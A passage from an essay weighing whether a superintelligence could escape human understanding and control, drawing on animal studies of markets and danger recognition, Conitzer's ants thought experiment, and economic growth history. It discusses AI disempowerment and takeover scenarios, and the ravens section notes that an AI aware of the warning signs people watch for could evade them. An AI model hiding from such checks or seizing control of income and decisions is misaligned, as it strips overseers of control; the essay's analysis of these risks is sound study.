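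The researchers then changed the prices and the monkeys' budgets to see whether their spending stayed consistent. Suppose a monkey has 12 tokens and buys 6 pieces of apple and 6 grapes at one token each. The price of apple then halves and the budget drops to 9 tokens, so the monkey can still just afford the same food. A consistent shopper should now buy at least as much apple as before. Switching to 4 pieces of apple and 7 grapes would be inconsistent, because the monkey could have bought that combination for 11 tokens at the old prices but chose something else. The capuchins passed tests of this kind. They also shared a well-known human bias. When two gambles had the same payoffs, they preferred the one that sometimes added a bonus to the food on display over the one that sometimes took food away.

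Animals can evidently respond sensibly to prices with very little understanding of what a price is. Chen and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which rats and pigeons, pressing levers for food, largely obeyed the laws of demand. The same behavior in capuchins therefore doesn't show that they understand money.

A later study of the same colony, *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* (Catapano, Buttrick and colleagues, 2014), looked for something closer to understanding by testing whether the monkeys treat a high price as a sign of quality. People tend to do this, and they report enjoying the same wine more when it is labelled $45 or $90 than when it is labelled $5 or $10. In one of the study's four experiments, eight monkeys learned that a token bought three pieces of one colour of gelatin but only one piece of another. When the monkeys had to pay, they chose the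 cheaper colour 81% of the time. When they could choose without paying, they took the more expensive colour 53% of the time, about what chance would produce.

Catapano and colleagues suggest that people learn to link price with quality by living in markets where better things usually cost more. The capuchins had learned what a token would buy, but they drew no conclusions about why one food cost more. This is weak evidence that they couldn't, because price was unrelated to quality in their market, and a monkey that understood the market perfectly would have behaved the same way. They had also eaten more of the cheaper food while learning the prices, which could have affected their later choices.

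### Monkeys that sell stolen phones

The macaques at the Uluwatu Temple in Bali trade without training from researchers. They steal objects from visitors and give them back when someone, usually a member of the temple staff, offers enough food. Leca, Gunst and colleagues filmed this population of 333 monkeys on 273 days for *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours* (2021). The practice has probably passed from one generation to the next for at least 30 years.

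After a monkey stole an empty container, such as a camera bag, people tried to buy it back only 8% of the time. For hats and shoes the figure was about 75%, for glasses 91%, and for electronic devices and wallets 99%. To find out whether the monkeys knew which objects people valued more, the researchers offered 15 of them a choice between a hat or shoe and a pair of glasses or a phone. Each monkey made 16 choices.

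| Age group | Successful thefts | Successful exchanges | Chose the glasses or phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juveniles | 39% | 72% | 45 of 80 times |
| Subadults | 62% | 89% | 68 of 80 times |
| Adults | 69% | 92% | 70 of 80 times |

Juveniles chose more or less at random, while older monkeys strongly preferred the items people would give the most to recover. Physical strength probably explains some of the improvement in stealing, since a small monkey struggles to pull a sandal off a tourist's foot, but it can't explain the choices in the test.

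Older monkeys also waited for more offers of food when they held something valuable. This could be partly because staff have more reason to keep offering food when a phone is at stake. But adults also turned down their least favourite food more often when they held a valuable object, which suggests they were bargaining. *Cohort dominance rank and “robbing and bartering” among subadult male long-tailed macaques* warns against treating the whole practice as economic, because the monkeys also spend time handling the objects before any exchange.

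These monkeys do better than Finney's insects because they can rank objects by how much people value them, even though the objects are useless to the monkeys. But to do this, an adult macaque only needs to have learned that phones bring food more reliably than hats. It does not need to know what a phone does or why a visitor would be upset to lose one.

### Telling dangerous people from harmless ones

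In Kenya's Amboseli National Park, elephants compete with the cattle of Maasai herders for food and water and occasionally kill people. The Maasai sometimes spear elephants in retaliation, according to *The Role of Animal Cognition in Human-Wildlife Interactions*. The Kamba, who are farmers, come into conflict with elephants much less often. *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) recognise human visual attention* summarises experiments on whether the elephants can tell the two groups apart. They feared clothes previously worn by a Maasai more than clothes previously worn by a Kamba, and reacted more aggressively to the red cloth typical of the Maasai than to white cloth. Recordings of Maasai men also alarmed them more than recordings of people less likely to carry a spear, such as Kamba men or Maasai women and boys.

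Crows can learn that a particular face is dangerous. *When to mob?* recounts how researchers wearing a mask caught and ringed some American crows. After that single experience, the birds could tell the dangerous mask from a neutral one, and they remembered it for up to five years. Crows that had not been there also learned to give alarm calls at the mask. Wild jackdaws can learn from each other in a similar way. In *Social learning about dangerous people by wild jackdaws*, Lee, Régli and colleagues (2019) played jackdaw alarm calls while an unfamiliar person appeared near the birds' nests. The birds were later more afraid of that person than a control group was.

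A mask can also defeat this kind of prediction. In *Rapid Learning and Long-Term Memory for Dangerous Humans in Ravens (Corvus corax)*, the same person wore both the dangerous and the neutral mask in each round of tests, and captive ravens scolded the dangerous one more. A trapper who knew this could change masks to avoid being recognised. People who learned to recognise the warning signs of a dangerous AI would have the same problem if the AI knew which signs they were looking for.

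### What it takes to understand an institution

All these animals learned some of the effects of human institutions. Understanding an institution also means knowing the rules that produce those effects. The philosopher John Searle summed up such rules in the formula "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of printed paper counts as money in a particular country because people there collectively treat it as money, so studying the paper itself would not reveal the rule.

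Institutions also involve roles and ownership. When a macaque takes a tourist's phone, the tourist still owns it, and the worker who buys it back is acting for the tourist. Adam Smith, whom Chen and colleagues quote, wrote that nobody had ever seen an animal signal to another "this is mine, that yours". The token studies don't refute him, because the monkeys traded with people, who had set up the market and kept it running. The studies also don't show that a monkey could never grasp ownership, since they didn't test for it.

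This difference matters most when the rules change. On 8 November 2016, the Indian government announced that its 500-rupee and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. The notes looked the same the next morning. Someone who understood money and heard the announcement knew that shops would soon refuse them, while a capuchin would have had to try spending one to find out. Similarly, if the Kenyan government paid herders for every cow they lost and the spearing stopped, elephants would go on fearing red cloth until they learned otherwise.

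People could learn a lot about a superintelligence by watching what it does. They might find that a bank it runs always lends to firms with certain accounts, and build their businesses around that pattern. But the bank's lending could change without warning for reasons they had never thought of. To foresee the change, they would need to understand why the bank lent as it did.

Most people manage with only a little understanding of human institutions. Few shoppers could explain how a central bank works, and they rely on others who can. People could rely on experts in the same way to understand a superintelligence, if some people could understand it, whereas an animal has no experts of its own species to ask about money.

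### If ants could give people orders

Limited understanding would be a problem even if a superintelligence did whatever people told it to. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, explores this by imagining that ants had somehow made people serve them. Vincent Conitzer is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford. He assumes that the people really do obey and leaves aside how the ants managed it. He then writes seven short memoirs by these people, each of whom lives under a different kind of instruction:

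1. People do jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never study disease, so when the ants start dying in large numbers, nobody knows what to do.
2. People get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. They therefore breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the ants and kill them, sometimes too late. The ants have no concept of a farm and could not understand what went wrong even afterwards.
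3. People may study the world in their spare time but still do only the usual jobs for the ants. They identify the fungus that is destroying the colonies and do nothing about it.
4. People may give the ants information but not act for them. They manage to tell the ants where to find food and where predators are, but cannot explain infection. Conitzer compares this to proposals for an AI that only answers questions.
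5. People may act on theories that ants can't understand, as long as ants would recognise the actions. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but an antifungal treatment is out of the question, and many colonies collapse.
6. People may do anything except alter the ant hills and the ants' surroundings. They protect the ants from new diseases, start work on meteorites and volcanoes, and fill other planets with laboratories for the purpose. The ants stay on Earth and never learn that other planets exist.
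7. People try to work out what ants would want if they knew what people know. After much controversy, a council decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster.

Conitzer concludes that none of these arrangements is completely satisfactory. If people may do only what ants understand, they cannot use the antifungal. If people have more freedom but must pursue a goal defined in the ants' own terms, they may end up farming anteaters. He admits some readers might accept the sixth arrangement, which at least keeps the ants safe. But it rules out changes the ants might have welcomed, such as slightly different ant hills that could survive on another planet.

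Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that could have opinions about relativity would no longer be much like an ant. The council might give up and maximise the ants' pleasure, but that would reflect the council's own view of what is good for them. Much then depends on whether there are moral facts for a superintelligence to discover. If there are, Conitzer thinks people might be more comfortable leaving decisions to it, though he notes that they might not like what it discovered.

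The memoirs also bear on the claim that a general superintelligence would dominate human decisions. The ants do best when people protect them from dangers the ants know nothing about, and in those cases people make every important decision. People obey the ants, but this gives the ants little control because they can't ask for anything they have no concept of.

Unlike the ants, people can give instructions about things they don't understand. A patient who knows no anatomy can tell a surgeon to do whatever gives the best chance of walking again, and to ask before doing anything irreversible. The patient can also get a second opinion or look up how the surgeon's earlier patients fared. An instruction to ask first could fail if the superintelligence had no way to explain the choice, but general concepts like "irreversible" should let people avoid at least some of the ants' disasters.

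Conitzer accepts that his argument applies only to an AI roughly as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. He suspects that many researchers who work on controlling superintelligence have a less capable system in mind, one whose decisions people could still usefully contribute to with a lot of effort and help.

### The case for a difference in kind

There are good reasons to think that people are not in the same position as other animals. A jackdaw can warn others about a person standing nearby, but it can't tell them about someone who might come next year, or discuss what would happen if trappers needed a permit. Language lets people describe things that are absent or imaginary, and writing lets them build on the work of people who died centuries ago. Science helps them find out which of their ideas are wrong. With much the same brains, people went from hunting with spears to working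 out how stars produce heat.

The physicist David Deutsch turns this into a general claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. Part of his argument is that people with pencil and paper can carry out any computation that a computer can, given enough time and memory. If thinking is a kind of computation, another mind could be faster or hold more at once, but technology could make up for both. Deutsch thinks that claiming some things would still be beyond people amounts to claiming that the world is not explicable.

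If Deutsch is right, quality superintelligence is impossible, and every superintelligence would be a speed superintelligence with a very good memory.

The weak point is the inference that a person who can carry out a computation can also understand it. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing what any of the characters mean. Likewise, a person who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand might reach its decision without knowing why it was a good one. Deutsch could reply that a mind running the right program would understand, but people can't install a new program in their own brains. They have to learn through reading, conversation and practice, and nobody has proved that every possible idea can be learned that way.

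The history of science supports Deutsch less than it seems to, because it records only what people have managed to understand. A history written by foxes would also list only successes, and it would omit the council because foxes don't understand what a council is.

### Could some things be closed to people?

The philosopher Colin McGinn defended the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never allow it to grasp that thing. Rats are closed to things that monkeys can grasp, and monkeys to things that people can. McGinn saw no reason for the series to end with people, whose minds are also products of evolution. His example was consciousness. He thought some natural property of the brain explains it, but that people could never form the concept of that property through introspection or by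 studying the brain.

Closure is hard to establish in any particular case. A problem that people have failed to solve for centuries may be closed to them, or they may just need a better idea. Someone in 1800 could have argued in a similar way that people would never understand how living things inherit their features. But McGinn's general point doesn't depend on his example of consciousness, and it seems at least as reasonable as Deutsch's confidence that nothing is closed.

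Conitzer leans towards McGinn's view. He finds it implausible that people happen to be near the upper limit of intelligence, given how recently they appeared. He takes more seriously the idea that language and culture might let them go on learning without limit, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of it. His evidence against it is that people still struggle to understand quantum physics intuitively a century after its discovery.

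This example counts against the prediction claim. Physicists may have no satisfying picture of what an electron is doing, but they can calculate the strength of its magnetism to more than ten significant figures, and experiments agree. They have also used the theory to design new devices, such as the laser, whereas no capuchin could use what it knows about tokens to design a bank. If people had equally good equations for a superintelligence's behaviour, their lack of intuition would hardly matter. But equations are much harder to write for an agent that reacts to forecasts about itself.

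### Too much to read

Even if people could in principle understand anything, they might not have enough time or memory. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over 60 years would read about 2.6 billion words. If the shortest complete explanation of a superintelligence's plan were ten times that long, nobody would live long enough to read it, however simple each sentence was.

A thousand people could divide the reading of a plan between them. Damien Sullivan, another member of the Extropians email list, pointed out in 1998 that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies build them. He thought such organisations were already a sort of superintelligence. But an aircraft is a favourable case, because its engineers can design the wings without knowing much about the engines. A few numbers describe how each affects the other. If every part of a plan depended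 on the details of every other part, a thousand readers with a page each would understand very little of it.

People also need the explanation before they have to decide. If a superintelligence proposed a response to an epidemic that was doubling every three days, and experts needed a month to understand the proposal, there would be about a thousand times as many cases when they finished. They might well approve it without reading it. Deutsch's claim is about what people could understand eventually, so even if it is true, people could have little control over urgent decisions.

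### Plans for an air conditioner

The last reason for doubt concerns knowledge rather than the brain. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) imagines showing people in the eleventh century two ways to cool a house. They could understand a plan to bring cool water from the river and run it over nearby surfaces. But they wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution without a demonstration or explanation, because they wouldn't know the facts that make it work. Yudkowsky calls an agent "strongly" uncontainable when it can win with options that people didn't imagine, couldn't invent and wouldn't understand even if they glimpsed them in advance.

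Under Vinge's Principle, an amateur can't predict a chess program's move but knows all the legal ones. Strong uncontainability goes further, in that the eleventh-century reader would not even have thought of the air conditioner as a possibility. Yudkowsky notes that an AI less capable than people overall could still surprise them just by searching among options that they find hard to handle.

However, the people in this example could have learned how an air conditioner works. Their brains were like those of modern engineers, and people in hot countries already kept water in porous jars, which cool by evaporation. A teacher could have started with the jars, then explained that an air conditioner evaporates a liquid inside the house, which takes up heat, and compresses the vapour outside, which makes it give off that heat. A good student might have followed this within a few weeks, and a working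 machine would have convinced everyone else in minutes. A goldfish could not learn this from any amount of teaching. The example is therefore evidence that people can fail to recognise a plan that works, but not that they are incapable of understanding it.

That is still a serious problem for anyone who has to approve the plan before having the lessons. People would also depend on a teacher, and the only one available may be the system whose plan they are trying to judge. They could check some of what it taught them, as an eleventh-century student could compress air in a cylinder and feel it grow warm. Other claims would be too slow or too dangerous to test. Researchers can partly find out by experiment how much people can learn from a machine that surpasses them, and they have tried this with chess grandmasters.

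People might also become more intelligent. In the 2008 interview, Vinge recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec had objected to the word "singularity" in 1982, because the transition would seem smooth to anyone who took part in it. "I intend to ride that curve," Moravec told him. Vinge accepted that his claim might be "a moot point" if people became more intelligent during the transition. Conitzer deliberately assumes that their brains stay much as they are. But Vinge was uneasy that part of society might absorb the changes and move away from the rest. Everyone else would then have to ask the enhanced people what the machines were doing, and might find the answer no easier to check.

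## What earlier economic transitions did to growth and power

People's circumstances changed most after the spread of farming and after the industrial revolution, periods that comparisons with other animals leave out. Each time, the world economy grew far faster than before. Industry also gave some groups of people great power over others. Some writers extrapolate from this history to how fast an economy with advanced AI would grow. Growth rates bear on the domination claim because slow human decisions are a greater disadvantage when everything around them speeds up. The history can also show who gained control when machines took over work.

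### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, who organised the 1998 debate on Vinge's singularity, describes economic history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly constant rate. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fits a series of these modes to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. Most of the estimates came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who used population figures to estimate early output because consumption per person had long been roughly constant. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer population estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million in 750,000 BC.

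Each mode is an exponential curve, and the model needs a way to join one curve to the next. Simply adding them gave a good fit only with four curves, and Hanson could find no natural meaning for one of these, which had a doubling time of 58 years. He preferred a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

C(x, y) = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a controls how abruptly one gives way to the other. If a is 1, the formula adds the two. If a is very large, C is close to whichever of x and y is larger, so the switch is sudden. If a is close to 0, the transition is slow. With this formula, three modes fit the data with an average error of 1.7%:

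| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Value of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times | 0.094 |

The date of 2020 for industry follows from the formula. The economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the ratio of the new mode's weight to the old one's is (y/x)ᵃ. This ratio doubles after about 1/a doublings of the new mode, which is less than half a doubling for farming but almost eleven for industry, or 67 years. The model therefore puts the world only about halfway through the industrial transition, which is why output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, rather than every 6.3. He suggests that farming displaced hunting quickly, relative to farming's own doubling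 time, because the two competed for land and labour. Farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories.

### A doubling time of 16 days

Hanson then considered how fast the economy would grow if another mode appeared with a similar speed-up. Industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days. Dividing this by 144, industry's speed-up over farming, gives 16 days. At that rate the economy would become more than seven million times larger in a year. Farming's speed-up of 246 would give about nine days. For a third ratio, Hanson used the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years before humans appeared. Hunting grew about 150 times faster than that, which gives 15 days.

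Hanson called this a "remarkably precise" estimate, but it rests on three ratios, one of which concerns brains rather than economies. No theory explains why the next speed-up should resemble the earlier ones. The date is even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A count based on brain growth gives 2072, and another method gives dates between 2067 and 2120.

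Hanson became more cautious about the forecast within months. In the May 2000 version of the paper, he wrote that, if the pattern held, the world "will likely see" such a change within the next century. In the October 2000 version, which Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes, he changed this to "could see" and gave a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less". He added in the October abstract that the evidence only "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

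He repeated the forecast in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), where an economy that doubles every 15 years speeds up by a factor of 60 to 250 and then doubles in "a week to a month". These numbers are inconsistent, since dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives a range of about three weeks to three months. The shorter range makes sense only with the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years, a pace the world economy has never reached.

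### Acceleration without separate modes

Growth may also have accelerated all along, without distinct modes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model of this kind to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Its core is the equation

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where y is output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is above 0, it is hyperbolic and speeds up as the economy gets bigger. The usual explanation for such a speed-up is that a larger population has more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. More ideas raise output, and for most of history more output meant more people.

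Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If one doubling takes T years, all later doublings together take about 2.2T years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With random shocks included, the model's median year for output becoming infinite is 2047.

Roodman does not expect infinite output, since the Earth receives limited energy from the sun. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than 200 years of fairly steady growth suggest. It could also collapse. In his simulation where growth used up natural resources, output shot up and then fell to zero.

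A well-known projection from 1960 is a warning about such models. The scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of equation to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, thinks they chose the date as a joke. The date has now passed, and the world population is about 8.3 billion.

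Neither Hanson's model nor Roodman's fits recent decades well. With Hanson's fitted values, the economy should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. Ignoring random shocks, Roodman's equation can reach infinity in 2047 only if growth in 2019 was already about 6.5% a year (1/(0.55 × 28)), but growth since 2000 averaged below 4%. For the nineteenth century, his model predicts too little growth. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated histories.

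Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth offers a plausible explanation for the slowdown. In the late nineteenth century, people in richer countries stopped having more children as they became wealthier. Higher output no longer led to more workers, which broke the feedback loop that had made growth accelerate. AI could restore the loop if it could do people's work, because a richer economy can build more computers even if nobody wants more children. This argument is based on how growth works, so it doesn't depend on the prehistoric data being reliable.

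### How good are the data?

The early population data may well be close to worthless. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced one influential set of estimates, for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He found that growth clearly sped up around the industrial revolution, but almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, so a one-off change fits at least as well as a long-running acceleration.

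The older trend depends heavily on uncertain population estimates. If there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 200 million in AD 1 and 450 million in 1500, the population doubled about every 1,770 years before AD 1 and every 1,280 years afterwards, so growth accelerated. If there were instead 300 million people in AD 1, the doubling times become 1,610 and 2,560 years, so growth slowed. Historians could easily be wrong about AD 1 by that much.

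Garfinkel's criticism of smooth acceleration also weakens the case for Hanson's model, because a constant rate of growth among hunters or early farmers is just as hard to establish from such numbers. One commenter defended smooth acceleration by arguing that three exponentials need more parameters and fit very badly after 1500, the period with the best data. The commenter accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to decide much. Perhaps neither model is right, and growth in each early era was an irregular mixture of booms and disasters that no simple curve describes.

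Archaeology could help a little in testing Hanson's growth model. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he notes that the model predicts a gradual change from foraging to farming, beginning around 100,000 years ago, rather than a sudden leap in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. As support, he cites finds of early stone-tipped spears and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan. But smooth acceleration also predicts gradual change, so these finds can't distinguish it from Hanson's model.

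Even modern growth may not be exponential. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If so, productivity takes as long to rise from 2 to 3 as from 1 to 2, and its percentage growth slowly declines unless something new happens.

Economic history is therefore good evidence that growth rates can change enormously, since modern growth is roughly a hundred times faster than medieval growth. It can't show when the next change will come or how large it will be. A doubling time of 16 days is best treated as an illustration of what a third transition could mean.

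### Growth forecasts for advanced AI

Economists have also tried to forecast growth from AI's possible effects on work. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) and *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) model economies in which machines take over more and more tasks. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public how they expected AI to affect the US economy. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses earlier studies to build scenarios for the world economy.

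| Source | Assumption | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu's estimate, in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | AI has modest effects over ten years | 0.12% a year from AI |
| Karger and colleagues, median of each group | Whatever progress respondents expect | 2.5% a year |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 | 3.5% a year |
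| Jones and Tonetti | Automation continues as in the past | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti | The whole economy automates like the computer industry | Infinite income around 2060 |
| Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's scenario, in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | Full automation over 20 years | 18% a year by 2045 |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI does all software research and 5% of research elsewhere | Infinite within six years |

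Most estimates from 2025 were at the low end. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the most exposed countries, according to Karger and colleagues. In a projection made with the Wharton Budget Model, AI raises GDP by only 1.5% by 2035.

The low forecasts depend mainly on what Jones and Tonetti call weak links. Many tasks are complements, meaning that doing one very well can't make up for doing another badly. Suppose, for illustration, that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. If machines could do tasks worth a share m of the economy in unlimited quantities, total output would be multiplied by 1/(1 − m). Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited software would make people only about 2% richer. Automating half of all tasks would double output, and automating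 99% would multiply it by 100, but output would still have a limit unless every task were automated.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) discusses why American growth stayed near 2% a year even though an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to choose which matrix to invert.

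That example also suggests why past computing may be a poor guide to a general superintelligence, which could choose the matrix as well. If mental tasks made up 60% of the economy in the illustration above, an unlimited supply of them would raise output 2.5-fold. Spread over ten years, that would be almost 10% growth a year, after which physical work would limit further growth. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), physical capital such as factories and machines would become the bottleneck once human thinking was no longer essential. A superintelligence could probably design good robots, but someone or something would still have to mine the metal and build them.

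The high forecasts assume that AI removes the bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues describe two feedback loops: better technology in one field speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then make more machines. But Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the common assumption in these models that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, because some experiments take months however many AI researchers there are.

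In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists expected growth of only 3.5% even if AI surpassed people at most tasks, a scenario they gave a 14% probability. Their views about this scenario varied widely. Some expected that war or social unrest would hold growth back, or that people would stop working. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about growth mostly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they expected different rates of AI progress. Advances in AI will not settle this disagreement until their effects on the economy are visible.

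Hanson's doubling time of 16 days is extreme even compared with most of the high forecasts. An economy growing 18% a year doubles in about four years, nearly a hundred times as long. That would still be faster growth than any large country has sustained over several decades, and if a parliament took four years to pass a law, the economy would roughly double in the meantime.

### Industrial power and other states

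Faster growth in one place can change who rules elsewhere. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick wrote that Europeans occupied or controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800, 67% in 1878 and 84% in 1914. These figures include former colonies such as the United States and Brazil, so they overstate how much land European governments ruled. The 1800 figure also reflects conquests made long before factories. Spain took Mexico with steel, horses, local allies and the help of smallpox. Industry later made it much cheaper to conquer the interiors of Africa and Asia by supplying telegraphs, fast-firing rifles and steamboats that could travel up rivers.

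China's large economy did little to protect it from Britain. Angus Maddison estimated that China's economy was about six times as large as Britain's in 1820. Britain won the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, partly because steamships could tow warships up rivers and attack in shallow water. The Treaty of Nanking forced China to hand over Hong Kong, open five ports and pay an indemnity. Later treaties exempted foreigners from Chinese courts and limited the tariffs China could charge. China's government stayed in office, but it could no longer make some decisions itself. China did not regain control of its tariffs until around 1930.

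Japan also had to sign unequal treaties after American warships, some of them steam-powered, arrived in 1853. Its new leaders, who took power in 1868, hired foreign engineers, sent students abroad, built railways and conscripted a modern army. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and it recovered full control of its tariffs in 1911. It also took Taiwan and annexed Korea, so it escaped domination partly by joining the states that dominated others. Ethiopia, with far less industry, kept its independence by buying modern rifles and defeating an Italian army in 1896.

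Japan needed about fifty years to catch up, and it had that much time because the leading economies were not growing very fast. Over fifty years, an economy that grows by 2% a year becomes about 2.7 times larger, while one that grows by 18% a year becomes almost 4,000 times larger. A country that fell behind in AI might therefore have much less time to respond than Japan did, although it could copy software more quickly than Japan could build shipyards.

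These cases strongly support one part of the domination claim. A moderate lead in technology was enough for people with ordinary human brains to take major decisions away from hundreds of millions of others. But people decided how to use that technology, as when the British government sent steamships to attack China. The most direct lesson for AI is therefore about what people or states with better machines might do to those without them.

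### Wages and the owners of machines

Control also shifted within industrial countries. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. Most of the gain went to profits. Other historians find somewhat faster wage growth, but few think ordinary workers received close to a full share in those decades. Handloom weavers did worst, and their earnings fell by more than half because power looms did the same job.

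During Britain's Industrial Revolution, factory owners decided which machines to install, and workers had little say. Trade unions were illegal until 1824, and most men could not vote. After textile workers smashed machines, Parliament protected the owners in 1812 by making frame-breaking punishable by death.

The pattern later reversed. Allen found that between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Many working men also gained the vote in 1867 and 1884. One of several reasons was that factories, mines and railways could not run without their workers, so strikes were expensive. Workers would lose some of this power if AI could do their work, which is why Kulveit and colleagues fear that disempowerment would be harder to reverse. The British case also shows that most people can gain little from a long period of growth even when their labour is still necessary.

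### What happened to the horses

Horses are the standard example of workers that machines made unnecessary. Railways at first increased the demand for horses, which hauled the extra goods to and from the stations. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915. Then cars, lorries and tractors replaced them, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left.

In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark attributes the decline of working horses to wages. Horses could have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but it would not have covered their feed. They had complemented one generation of machines, but the next generation replaced them. Their decline refutes the idea that new technology must always create enough new work for those it displaces.

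Unlike horses, people can learn new jobs, own shares in the machines, and vote for pensions or against a technology. Horses also never had control to lose. People bred them for work, and it was people who decided to stop when tractors and other machines took over that work. The six to seven million horses in America today exist mostly because people enjoy riding and racing, so they depend on human preferences, as mountain gorillas do.

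### Why electricity took decades

Electric power was commercially available in the early 1880s, but American factories gained little from it until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power, and they did not supply half until around 1920.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, and owners built upwards to keep the shafts short. The first factories to electrify often replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, so they saved some fuel but changed little else.

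The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, house them in light single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. This required new buildings, new designs and managers who knew how to use them, so owners of working steam factories had good reason to wait until their old equipment wore out.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons. The comparison with electrification is strongest where firms have to rebuild something physical or where the law requires a person to take responsibility. It is weaker for work already done on computers, since a firm can replace one program with another in a day. An AI could also plan a firm's new arrangement and then operate it, whereas electric motors could not help managers redesign the factory. New firms might benefit first, since they can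 organise around AI from the start and have no old methods to replace.

### Muscle and judgement

Industrial machines mostly replaced muscle and left judgement to people. James Watt's governor was one exception. Its two spinning balls closed a valve when a steam engine ran too fast, so a person no longer had to judge when to adjust it. But people still chose the speed it maintained. Each machine made human judgement more valuable, because a person directing an engine could achieve more than one directing a horse. Control over the results moved from weavers to factory owners and from Beijing to London, but it stayed with people.

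*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how human labour has always complemented machines, so as people built more machines, a shortage of labour eventually limited what they could produce. AI that could replace this labour would remove the limit. It would also remove the reason control stayed with people, since directing machines is work that a general superintelligence could do better.

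Hanson compares automation to a rising sea. The tasks people do best are on high ground, and the water covers those that machines do more cheaply. For two centuries the water rose slowly up a slope, but if many human tasks lie on a plateau, a small further rise could flood most of them at once. He expected this to favour decentralised organisations with "fast machine minds in key positions of authority", while slow human committees and regulators lost influence. In his scenario, many people would still live well from the land and businesses they owned.

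Ownership may protect people less than he suggests. Models of AI and growth often assume that human-owned companies receive the income from AI. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, if AI systems came to control that income themselves, growth would accelerate but people would no longer benefit from it. The industrial revolution offers no precedent for this, because steam engines could not control income or persuade their owners to invest in more engines.

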